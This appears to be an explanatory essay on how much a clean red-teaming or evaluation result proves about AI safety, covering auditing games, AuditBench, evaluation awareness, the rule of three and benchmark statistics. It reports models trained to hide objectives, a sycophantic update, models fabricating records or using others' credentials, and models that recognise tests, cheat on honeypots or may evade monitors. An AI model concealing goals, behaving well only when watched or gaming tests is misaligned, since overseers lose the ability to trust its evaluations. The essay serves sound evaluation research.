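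Suppose a model has a flaw that only a certain trick can reach, and half of all experts would think of that trick. Experts who think of it succeed with 1% of their prompts, and the others never succeed. The average success rate is 0.5% per prompt, and 1,000 independent prompts at that rate would expose the flaw 99.3% of the time. But if one expert sends all 1,000 prompts, the chance is only about 50%, because it depends almost entirely on whether that expert thinks of the trick. If testers never raise false alarms, finding nothing in this case gives 1 bit of evidence that the flaw is absent, while treating the prompts as independent would give more than 7 bits.

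A second trial has to start from the beginning, with a different operator or a new random seed and without the first tester's notes. Ten experts working separately would find the flaw in this example 99.9% of the time. Ten experts who had all learned from the same papers might all miss the same trick, so their work would be closer to one trial than to ten. Kaur thinks evaluators are most likely to misuse her method in their own favour by counting prompts as trials.

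### Planting faults in software

Fault seeding is the oldest way to measure a detection rate. A programmer adds, say, 20 bugs to a program without telling the testers where they are. If the testers find 15, their detection rate for bugs of that sort is about 75%.

Engineers also use the method to estimate how many natural bugs remain. If the same testers found 30 natural bugs, and these are as easy to find as planted ones, the program had about 40 natural bugs and about 10 are left. If they found no natural bugs, the 15 planted bugs they found show that they were capable of finding some.

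Mutation testing automates the idea. A tool makes many copies of a program, each with one small change, such as "less than" in place of "less than or equal to". It runs the program's tests on every copy, or "mutant". The mutation score is the share of mutants that fail at least one test. Some changes don't affect what the program does, so no test could catch them. Unless somebody removes those mutants, the score will understate how good the tests are.

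### Positive controls and auditing games

A laboratory that tests blood for a virus also tests a sample known to contain the virus. If the test misses that one, nobody should trust the negative results from the same batch. This sample is a positive control, and the equivalent in AI is a model with a known flaw. Kaur says that AI laboratories routinely build suitable models but almost never report how often their testers catch the flaw, and that without this rate nobody can weigh a null result at all.

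A flawed model is a useful control only if its flaw is about as hard to find as the one people are worried about. Anthropic's "helpful-only" versions of its models, for example, have no safeguards, so getting a harmful answer out of one shows that the testers can recognise a harmful answer, but not that they could find a narrow gap in working safeguards.

Marks and colleagues, at Anthropic and elsewhere, built a harder one for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They first trained a language model on documents about errors in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. They then trained it to exploit some of those errors, and it went on to exploit others that were described only in the documents. Its hidden objective, in effect, was to do whatever reward models scored highly. They also trained it not to reveal this objective.

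Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective or how it had been trained. Three had access to the model's internals and training data, and all three found the objective, using a mixture of prompting, searches through the training data and tools for reading the model's internal activity. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and did not find the objective.

Three of the four teams found the flaw, which gives an estimated detection rate of 75%, but with so few teams the 95% confidence interval runs from 19% to 99%. Even this interval overstates the precision, because the calculation treats the teams as interchangeable when one had much less to work with. Repeating the game would narrow the interval, but each team can play only once because afterwards it knows the answer.

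*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by using an AI agent as the auditor. The researchers planted one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests, in each of 56 copies of Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B. They used two methods of planting each behaviour and two methods of training the model not to confess to it. In each run, the agent investigated one model over a fixed length of about 25,000 tokens (word fragments), then made ten guesses at the planted behaviour. The researchers counted the run as a success if any guess was right, and did 16 runs for each combination of model and set of tools.

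The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs using ordinary chat and in 58% using the best tool, which had another model write varied text fragments for the target to continue. The continuations often contained information that the target would not reveal in conversation. The hardest models had learned their behaviour from example conversations and had received the stronger training against confessing. On these models, the agent's average success rate across all tools was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points.

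The table shows how much a null result would lower the probability that the model had the behaviour at these rates, assuming no false alarms and a probability of 50% beforehand.

| Test in AuditBench | Detection rate | Bits from a null result | Chance that the model has the behaviour anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest models, average over tools | 22.2% | 0.4 | 44% |
| All models, ordinary chat | 35.5% | 0.6 | 39% |
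| All models, best tool | 58.0% | 1.3 | 30% |
| Easiest models, best tool | 86.6% | 2.9 | 12% |

Even these averages hide large differences between flaws. In one group of models, the agent noticed a bias against AI regulation in only 1 of 16 runs with ordinary chat, but in 15 of 16 with the best tool. When the agent also had summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated auditing program, it found a habit of deferring to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but found a hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37, down from 60. It had spent less time exploring and more time following up possible problems Petri had flagged. A claim such as "our red team has a detection rate of 60%" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the flaw and the tools.

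AuditBench also doesn't measure the false-alarm rate. The agent always has to make ten guesses, so it would make ten about a sound model too. Sheshadri and colleagues found that one tool, which altered a model's internal activity to make it more honest, often led models to report misbehaviour they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on false leads.

### Whether planted flaws resemble natural ones

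Any flaws in a released model will be natural ones, not ones researchers planted, so a detection rate measured on planted flaws is useful only if natural flaws are about as easy to find.

*Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (Just et al., 2014) compared mutants, which are small artificial bugs planted in a program, with 357 real bugs from five open-source programs. For 73% of the real bugs, tests that exposed the bug also caught mutants that the other tests had missed. Mutants were therefore reasonable stand-ins for most real bugs, but more than a quarter of the real bugs had no counterpart among the usual mutants.

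The same check is harder to run on language models because researchers have no comparable stock of well-understood natural flaws. Planted flaws are probably easier to find. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow extra training changes a small and fairly readable part of a model, whereas a flaw that develops during ordinary training may be spread more widely. Their agent also knew that there was something to find. A tester examining a real model doesn't know this and may give up sooner.

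However, the researchers trained their models to keep the behaviour secret, whereas many natural flaws are not hidden. A model that makes up references, for example, will do so for anyone who asks for references.

The comparison is therefore more useful when testers do badly. If they miss most planted flaws, there is little reason to trust them to find subtler or more diffuse ones. Testers who catch nearly all the planted flaws may only be good at catching the kind that researchers know how to plant. Sheshadri and colleagues recommend using models trained in many different ways, since nobody knows which of them future models will resemble.

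Developers could also give new testers an old version of a model with a natural flaw that its original testers missed, without telling them what the flaw is. In FAR.AI's comparison of four models, the two that broke served as natural controls for the two that didn't.

### Too little access or time

A team that finds a flaw in a week with full access might not find it in an afternoon through a chat window. A detection rate therefore applies only to tests under similar conditions, and testers often work under poor conditions. In the game run by Marks and colleagues, the only team that failed was the only one limited to sending prompts. In UK AISI's 2025 game on deliberate underperformance, summarised by Sheshadri and colleagues, access to the models' inputs and outputs alone was not enough to identify the underperforming models.

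However, access to a model's internals raises testers' detection rate only if they can make sense of what they see. The best tools in AuditBench did not need this access, and on the models trained more strongly against confessing, tools that used the internals made the agent slightly worse on average. In one case, a tool identified internal activity related to programming-test inputs, which were directly relevant to the hidden behaviour, but the agent still asked general questions about puzzles and coding.

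Outside testers may also have to rely on very few tests. The nonprofit METR evaluated an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi inferred from METR's account that it could not run many tests, and called its evidence close to anecdotal. METR thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate Anthropic's AI research, but appropriately said that it was uncertain.

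OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes three approaches: fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and automated auditors that use a large amount of computing power to search for misbehaviour. According to РБК-Україна's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ*, a Ukrainian news report on the post, the company cautions that what such auditors find depends on their methods, access and resources. The auditors found misbehaviour including models that used other people's credentials to finish a task and models that fabricated records. These findings show that the auditors can catch flaws that arise naturally, but nobody can calculate a detection rate from them without knowing how many flaws the auditors missed.

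### Flaws nobody looked for

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, agreed with their doubts and encouraged impulsive plans. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained what had gone wrong. The update had done well in the usual tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy, and the company went ahead because of the good results.

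Those tests had a detection rate close to zero for sycophancy, so passing them was no evidence that the model was free of it. More skill or better access would have made little difference. The AuditBench agent reliably found flattery, one of the planted behaviours, by chatting with the model it was auditing, so a fairly simple test would probably have been enough if someone had thought to run it.

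The expert testers had noticed something that made them uneasy, but the company gave more weight to the favourable measurements. A detection rate therefore has to cover the whole procedure, including how the company responds to testers' warnings. If a team notices and reports 80% of flaws but its managers dismiss half of those warnings, the procedure catches only 40%.

Automated testing can have the same gap. Petri's standard scenarios concentrate on dramatic opportunities for sabotage, and Sheshadri and colleagues think this is why Petri did poorly on some of the less dramatic behaviours in their study. A developer that used only those scenarios could collect thousands of clean transcripts without learning much about a model's everyday habits, such as flattery.

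### Models that recognise a test

A language model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently during the test, even if nobody intended it to. Researchers call the ability to detect a test evaluation awareness. A car maker can produce a similar effect deliberately by programming an engine to run cleanly whenever it detects an emissions test.

OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found that models' awareness of being tested affects their behaviour. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), they trained OpenAI's model o3 to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, and the rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models often mentioned in their written reasoning that they were probably being tested. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers increased this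 awareness and more common when they reduced it. Some of the drop may therefore have come from models recognising the test.

Newer models are better at telling tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to distinguish 413 records of tests from 333 records of real use. They scored the models by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen record of real use. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI did better than its predecessors.

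These scores come from asking models whether they are being tested, so they don't show whether a model would consider this unprompted or act on the answer. A model's written reasoning gives some indication, but a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that, for all six models studied, simple classifiers could separate test prompts from ordinary ones using the model's internal activity.

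The system cards for the latest models also report more signs of evaluation awareness than in their predecessors. thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more such signs than GPT-6 Astra. For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic used tools that read the model's internal activity during an automated audit. In 43% of the transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1, the readings suggested that the model had treated the situation as a test and let that shape a substantive choice. To correct the audit's result, a reader needs to know whether those choices were better or worse than they would otherwise have been, and by how much, but cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complains that the company gives little or no estimate of this.

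A small experiment on the closely related Fable 5.2 suggests that testers may be less likely to find a flaw when the model is told it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) used a honeypot, a task with a deliberate opportunity to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line had hardly any effect on the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

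If a tester runs such a task ten times, a model that cheats 34% of the time has a 98% chance of being caught at least once, but a model that cheats 7% of the time has only a 52% chance. Fable 5.2 had a cheating rate near zero on almost all of peralice's other honeypots, yet it cheated on an ordinary programming task with a flawed scoring rule. The author did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

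OpenAI found the opposite effect in a study from November 2026. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how well six models respected warnings in a test and in similar real work. All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. Their performance seemed to depend on what they thought the test was for. They succeeded 61% of the time when they guessed correctly that it was about respecting warnings, but only 23% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions, presumably because they treated the warning as a trick. The tests only approximately matched the real cases, but the result suggests that evaluation awareness can also cause false alarms.

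Other evidence suggests that the effect is often small. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that reasoning models act much the same whether or not they say they are being tested. The effect varies between models and tests, so a developer has to measure it for the model it wants to release.

Where models do behave better in tests, a positive control can overstate the detection rate. Kaur notes that this happens if the control model doesn't recognise tests and the real one does. She adds that if a model adopts a single strategy once it infers that it is being tested, that strategy limits how much all the tests together can reveal.

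Suppose that half of all unsafe models recognise every test and behave perfectly in it. For the team with a 90% detection rate and a 10% false-alarm rate, one clean campaign is then worth only 0.7 bits, down from 3.17. Further clean campaigns weaken the evidence, because a model that recognises tests passes all of them, while an acceptable model eventually sets off a false alarm. Five clean campaigns together are worth about 0.2 bits. Seven are slight evidence that the model is unsafe, because such a long clean record is a reason to suspect that it recognises the tests.

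Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1 reports that the company's monitoring found no sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below one's ability, and no long-term strategic deception. It also says that the model is among the most capable Anthropic has tested at controlling what appears in its written reasoning and at completing secret side tasks without detection. Anthropic takes this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. If it is, monitoring is less likely to catch these behaviors, and finding none is weaker evidence of safety than it was for earlier models.

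Testers can try to make their tests more realistic, but a scenario that fools one generation of models may not fool the next. With access to a model's internals, they can also try to suppress its recognition that it is being tested. Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, so they had a known case of the problem to use as a positive control. Adjusting the model's internal activity made it behave during a test as it did with real users.

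When neither method is available, testers can decline to give a verdict. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* mentions an outside evaluator that refused to issue an alignment assessment in 2026 because the model seemed to recognise that it was being evaluated. Most developers would rather publish a clean result, but it would be no evidence of safety if the model behaved well only because it knew it was being tested.

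## What failure rate a clean record rules out

A model that answers millions of requests will sometimes fail, so developers often want to claim that it fails rarely rather than never. A clean record can support that claim, and a simple calculation shows how low a failure rate it supports. The calculation assumes that each test is drawn independently from the requests the model will meet in use, which is seldom true of red teaming. Even if it were true, a clean record of the usual length would be compatible with thousands of failures over millions of requests.

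### The rule of three

Let p be the probability that the model fails on one request. The chance that it passes n requests in a row is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

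p ≈ 3/n

Hanley and Lippman-Hand brought this "rule of three" to doctors in their 1983 article *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) urged surgeons to remember it whenever they read of a complication rate of zero. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a death has ruled out only death rates above about 3%.

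AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If a model passes all of them, the upper limit on its failure rate under the exact formula is 0.57%, or one request in 174. The largest test set that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 prompts, and passing them all lowers the limit to 0.14%, or one in 701.

At a rate of 0.57%, a million requests would produce about 5,700 failures. The larger test set still doesn't rule out a rate that would produce about 1,400. A developer would need about three million clean trials to bring the limit down to one failure per million requests.

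The 95% in these calculations means that if the true failure rate is above the limit, a clean record of that length comes up less than one time in twenty. The chance that the rate is below the limit may not be 95%, because it also depends on how likely different rates were before testing, just as Anna's conclusion about her key depended on her starting odds.

The limit is also not an estimate of the failure rate, which may well be zero. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* criticises the rule of three on this point, because its pessimism builds up when people add several limits together. If a model passes 520 prompts for each of ten kinds of harm, adding the ten 95% limits gives a total failure rate of up to 5.7%. But if all ten rates were at their limits, the chance of passing every set would be 0.05 to the tenth power, which is practically zero. The correct 95% limit on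 the sum of the ten rates is about 0.6%.

### Hours and miles without failure

Reliability engineers faced the same problem when computers began to fly aircraft and shut down nuclear reactors. One commonly quoted requirement for airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours of operation. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of such a failure over 30 years.

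Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how much a period of perfect working tells someone who begins with no idea of the failure rate. They represented that ignorance by giving every possible rate equal weight. After t0 hours without a failure, the probability of surviving another t hours is then

t0 / (t0 + t)

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failing, and a 9% chance of running for another 10,000. An even chance of a billion more failure-free hours would require a billion failure-free hours of testing first.

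Starting with a more favourable opinion of the system helps less than one might hope. In one published example, the system is required to have an even chance of surviving a million hours, and it is tested for 1,000 hours without failure. An observer who then concludes that it meets the requirement must have thought, before the test, that it had a 46% chance of surviving a million hours. The test raised that estimate by only four percentage points, to 50%.

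Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, reached a similar conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They considered a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. On average, it would run for about ten billion hours, or more than a million years, before failing. Even if 10,000 copies were tested at once, the first failure would take about 114 years on average.

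They found an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly but that engineers can test quickly. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the million years of testing shrink to 1.3 years. Developers can speed up the testing of language models in a similar way, because they can run many copies in parallel and don't have to wait for users to think of questions. A large company can therefore run three million trials, at least if a program can judge the answers.

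When testers can't speed up testing, showing that a failure rate is low can take years. In 2013, road crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated in *Driving to Safety* that autonomous cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate was no higher. By the rule of three, that distance is 3 divided by the human death rate. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover it. If deaths do occur, as they probably would, estimating the rate to within 20% would take the same fleet 8.8 billion miles and about 400 years.

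Google's cars drove about 1.3 million miles by themselves between 2009 and 2015 without a fatal crash. By the same rule, that record ruled out only death rates more than 200 times the rate for human drivers.

RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) says that it may be impossible to gauge the safety of autonomous cars accurately until large numbers of them are in use. Ten thousand cars could drive 275 million miles in less than seven weeks, but they would already have to be on the road. AI developers face the same difficulty with rare failures, because a popular model can handle more requests in a day than its testers sent in months.

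### When testers repair what they find

The rule of three applies to one unchanging system, but developers usually fix the flaws they find and keep testing. Littlewood and Strigini give data from a command and control program whose engineers tried to fix each fault as it appeared. After 40 failures and 6,380 units of running time, the expected time to the next failure was 289 units. After 130 failures and 74,364 units, it was 1,054. Total running time had grown nearly twelvefold but the expected time to failure had grown less than fourfold, because the faults that caused frequent failures were found early and fixing each remaining one improved reliability less.

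Bishop and Bloomfield (1996), in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, derived a limit for this situation that needs only the number of faults at the start. Take a fault that causes failures at a rate of λ per hour. The chance that it stays hidden for t hours is e^(−λt), where e is about 2.718. A fault can cause later failures only if it has survived until then, so its expected contribution to the failure rate after t hours is

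λ × e^(−λt)

This is small for frequent faults, which the engineers have almost certainly removed, and small for very rare ones, which hardly ever cause trouble. The worst fault lies in between. The derivative with respect to λ is e^(−λt) × (1 − λt), which is zero when λ = 1/t. Putting that value back gives a contribution of 1/(et). For N faults, the expected failure rate is therefore at most

N / (et)

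A program that starts with ten faults and runs for 1,000 hours, with repairs along the way, should afterwards fail no more often than once in about 272 hours. This limit holds whatever the failure rates of the individual faults are. Bishop and Bloomfield think it is too pessimistic by less than a factor of ten for most realistic software. When they checked it against an experiment in which engineers had removed 31 known faults from a set of programs, most of the observed times between failures were longer than the limit implied.

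The derivation assumes that engineers repair each fault as soon as it causes a failure, that a repair does not affect the other faults, and that the pattern of use stays the same. If it takes d failures to diagnose a fault, the limit becomes d times as high.

These assumptions suit a mass-produced program better than a language model. Retraining a model can change its behaviour anywhere, and attackers change the pattern of use on purpose. The value of N is also unclear. Engineers can estimate how many bugs a program has from the length of its code, but nobody has a comparable way to count a language model's weaknesses, and there is no settled view of what counts as one weakness.

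### What a justified prior can add

All these pessimistic results come from treating the clean record as nearly the only evidence. Strigini, quoted in Jones's *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), defended the conclusion from the RAND figures that car makers would have to wait a long time, provided that accident-free driving is their only evidence of safety.

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022) argues that people who have prior information should use it, especially when no failure has occurred, because different ways of representing ignorance then give different answers. For instance, after 520 clean requests, two standard ignorance priors put the chance that the next one fails at 0.19% and 0.10%. The paper also warns that using a 95% limit in later calculations to be on the safe side can lead to bad decisions.

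Experts can rarely defend a complete probability distribution over failure rates. Conservative Bayesian inference therefore starts from one or two beliefs they can defend, and uses the least favourable distribution consistent with them. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) argue for treating such judgements formally, since safety arguments will continue to involve expert opinion anyway.

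Consider an expert who has good grounds to be 90% sure that a model has no flaw of a certain kind, but won't say anything about the failure rate if it does have one. After n clean trials, the least favourable assumption is roughly that a flawed model fails once in n requests. By the same calculation that Bishop and Bloomfield used, the chance that such a model passes n trials and then fails the next is about 1/(en). The chance that the next request fails is therefore at most about

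(0.1 / 0.9) × 1/(en)

For 520 clean trials this is 0.008%, or about one in 12,700. Before testing, the expert's belief alone allowed a 10% chance of failure, because a flawed model might fail every time. Even a short clean record can rule out high failure rates, and the expert's belief accounts for the low rates that the record can't rule out.

Over a longer period, the prediction depends almost entirely on the prior belief. With Littlewood and Strigini's ignorance prior, a model that has passed 520 trials has a 0.05% chance of getting through the next million requests without a failure. With the expert's prior, the chance is at least 90%, but the expert already believed that before anyone ran a test. *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects* reaches the same general result for software: a program that probably has no defects can have a high chance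 of surviving a further period of any length.

The expert therefore needs to justify the 90%, possibly from the developer's past record. If a method has produced n flawless systems out of n, and the observer started with no opinion about it, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that the next system will also be flawless at (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes would give 92%. They doubt that most software methods have a documented record of this sort, and the record for language models is worse, since every safeguard in the industry has let some narrow jailbreaks through. An expert might reasonably be 90% sure that a simple filter never passes a certain string of characters, but it is hard to see what would justify the same confidence that a new model will never help anyone make a weapon.

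### How many prompts are enough

Kaur asks how many prompts a developer needs before a clean result is informative. She compares an unsafe model, which does harm at a given rate, with an acceptable one that does harm half as often. The table gives the number of independent prompts a model must pass to meet each standard.

| What the clean result should achieve | Unsafe rate 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
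|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds that the model is unsafe | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Give an unsafe model less than a 5% chance of passing | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Cut the odds to a tenth | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Cut the odds to a hundredth | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

A developer needs about ten times as many prompts to test equally well for a harm that is ten times rarer. If an unsafe model produces the harm once in 100 requests, passing AdvBench's 520 prompts is enough to cut the odds that a model is unsafe to a tenth of their earlier value. But an unsafe model that produces the harm once in 10,000 requests would pass AdvBench 95% of the time. How far the odds need to fall depends on how much harm releasing an unsafe model would do.

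For the rarest harms, Kaur thinks developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other evidence. A skilled red team may provide it. At a harm rate of one in 1,000, a fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts to match one clean campaign by a team with a 90% detection rate and a 10% false-alarm rate.

Showing that one model is safer than another takes more prompts than showing that a single model is fairly safe. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between harm rates of 1% and 0.5%, a developer needs about 3,700 prompts for each model. With AdvBench, the chance is only 23%.

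Kaur found that a clean record can be stronger evidence than one observed failure. For example, on AdvBench, an unsafe model with a harm rate of 1% should produce about five harmful answers, while an acceptable model with a rate of 0.5% should produce between two and three. The unsafe model has a 0.5% chance of producing none and the acceptable model has a 7.4% chance, so a clean record favours the acceptable model by almost 14 to 1.

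The two kinds of evidence are equally strong at a harm rate of

ln(1/r) / (2n(1 − r))

where r is the acceptable rate divided by the unsafe one, here a half. For 520 prompts this "crossing rate" is 0.13%. Above it the clean sheet is stronger, and below it the single failure is. With r at a half, the crossing rate is also the rate at which an unsafe model has an even chance of passing the whole benchmark, which makes the result easier to understand. When an unsafe model would probably have failed at least once, a record without failures is informative. When it would probably have passed anyway, a failure is the more telling outcome.

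The comparison is a little less dramatic than it sounds, because a single failure is also evidence of safety at rates above 0.27%, twice the crossing rate. If an unsafe model would be expected to give five harmful answers, seeing only one suggests that the model is acceptable. At a rate of 1%, a clean record favours the acceptable model by about 14 to 1, and a single failure still favours it by about 7 to 1. In Kaur's result, a single failure counts against the model and a clean record counts more strongly in its favour only at rates between 0.13% and 0.27%.

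Her paper is a single-author preprint, and she says the mathematics is elementary and the basic formula dates from 1983. The harm rates are assumptions, because developers have published few estimates. The sample sizes follow from the formula whatever the true rates are, but a developer has to decide which rate it is worried about before it can use the table to judge whether a benchmark is adequate. For a catastrophic harm, the sensible rate depends on how many requests the model will receive and how many failures anyone could tolerate, and it can easily fall in the right-hand column or beyond it.

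### Prompts that resemble each other

The prompts in a benchmark are usually not independent. Authors often write a few dozen templates and fill each with different details, so a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. Statisticians correct for this with the design effect. If prompts come in groups of m, and ρ measures how strongly the results within a group go together, from 0 for not at all to 1 for completely, then

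design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

The effective sample size is the number of prompts divided by the design effect. With groups of 25 and a ρ of only 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so 520 prompts count as about 153 independent ones. The upper limit on the failure rate after a clean run then rises from 0.57% to about 1.9%, or 19,000 failures in a million requests. If ρ were 1, the 520 prompts would count as only 21, one for each group, and the limit would be about 13%. Kaur warns that using the effective sample size in the rule of three gives a rough approximation and recommends a statistical model of the groups instead. Under either method, the clean run is weaker evidence than it would be if the prompts were independent.

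The same problem arises when a tester sends one prompt several times. Kaur gives an example from Anthropic's 2023 report on Claude 2. The company sampled five answers to each of 328 prompts, for a total of 1,640. Four prompts drew an answer worse than a standard refusal, which gives a 95% range of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts that can cause harm. The share of harmful answers is what matters to users, but nobody can calculate it from the report, which doesn't give the number of harmful answers. For one of the four prompts, about half the samples were harmful, so the five answers to a prompt were clearly not independent trials.

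### A scorer that misses failures

So far, the arithmetic has assumed that whoever judges the answers notices every failure. If the scorer notices only a share s of them, a clean record limits the rate of noticed failures to 3/n and the rate of actual failures to

3 / (s × n)

A scorer that catches half the failures doubles the limit for 520 prompts to 1.15%, and one that catches a tenth raises it to 5.7%. Testers can estimate s, the share of failures the scorer catches, by giving it answers known to be failures, just as they can estimate a red team's detection rate.

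Automated testing makes the reliability of the judging more important. Butler and Finelli noted that deciding whether a program's answer is correct often takes longer than running the program, so anyone who wants millions of trials has to leave the judging to a machine. Littlewood and Strigini revisited their own argument in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), about 20 years after first submitting it. They found that faster, cheaper computers had made very long tests feasible, and that confidence now depended more on whether the testing equipment, including the part that judges the results, was trustworthy.

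More trials can't remove doubt about whether the scorer recognises the failure in question. A developer might have run three million clean trials but think there is a 10% chance that its scorer can't recognise the failure at all. If it can't, those trials would have come out clean at any failure rate, and so would another three million with the same scorer. Spending an hour reading a sample of the answers might reduce the doubt.

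### Tests unlike real use

A clean record puts an upper limit on the failure rate only for requests like those in the test. Littlewood and Strigini observed that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another, because people use it differently. In *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, Bishop and Povyakalo treat a confidence limit as specific to one pattern of use and show how to recalculate it when the pattern changes.

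If one type of request makes up 2% of the test but 10% of real use, the worst case is that all the failures are in that type. Failures will then be five times as frequent in use as in the test, and the 0.57% limit becomes 2.9%. If the test contains no requests of that type, the clean record sets no limit on how often the model fails on them. For example, a model that handles English safely but fails on 5% of requests in other languages will pass any number of English prompts. If a fifth of its users write in other languages, it will fail on 1% of all requests.

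Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench, another well-known set of harmful prompts, with 9,089 questions that real users had put to chatbots. On one standard measure of text similarity, the benchmark prompts scored 0.18 against each other and 0.057 against the real questions. Few users ask for anything harmful, so this difference is unsurprising, and it doesn't make the benchmarks bad tests of resistance to attack. The benchmark prompts may closely resemble real attacks, but checking this would take a large public collection of real attacks, and Kaur knows of none. She thinks building one is more urgent than enlarging the existing benchmarks.

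Without such a comparison, passing a harmful-prompt benchmark sets no numerical limit on the failure rate in ordinary use or under attack. A developer could sample its own traffic to get a limit for ordinary use. Getting one for attacks is harder, because future attackers may use methods that nobody has tried yet.

### Estimating what nobody has seen

The rule of three uses only the number of trials and the fact that none failed. Testers usually know more, and several methods use the extra information to estimate what further testing would reveal.

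One goes back to Alan Turing and his colleague I. J. Good, who worked on German codes during the Second World War. They wanted to estimate the probability that the next item would be of a kind they had never seen. Their answer was

number of kinds seen exactly once / number of observations

A naturalist who has caught 1,000 butterflies, including 12 species caught only once each, should estimate about a 1.2% chance that the next butterfly will belong to a new species. If every species had turned up many times, the collection would probably be nearly complete.

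The computer scientist Marcel Böhme applied this idea to fuzzing, in which a tool runs a program on many automatically generated inputs to try to make it crash. A fuzzing run that finds no error still leaves a residual risk, the probability that the next input would have revealed one. The tool can record which parts of the code each input reaches, and these parts can be counted as species. If inputs still often reach new code, the run has not gone on long enough. Böhme and his colleagues argued in 2021 that the chance of reaching new code is a good upper limit on the residual risk.

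They also found that the usual formulas substantially underestimate the risk when applied to modern fuzzers. These fuzzers keep the inputs that reached new code and build further inputs from them, so their chance of finding an error increases as they go, but the formulas assume that it stays constant. An engineer who relies on the formulas might need to run the fuzzer for orders of magnitude longer to reach the level of safety they seem to show. Human red-teamers also build on whatever worked a little, so the formulas probably underestimate the risk for their testing too.

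Testers could still use Good and Turing's estimate as a rough check. They would sort the model's responses into kinds, such as outright refusals, partial answers and answers that leak a detail, and count the kinds that appeared only once. Many such kinds would be a reason to keep testing, even if none was a failure. Having none would not prove that the search was complete, because after 1,000 trials without a failure the estimate can be zero while the rule of three still allows a failure rate of 0.3%.

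A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) therefore estimate a prompt's elicitation probability, the probability that it produces the behaviour in question, instead of recording only whether it led to a failure. Two prompts may both look safe after ten tries, even if one would produce a dangerous answer once in a thousand tries and the other once in a billion.

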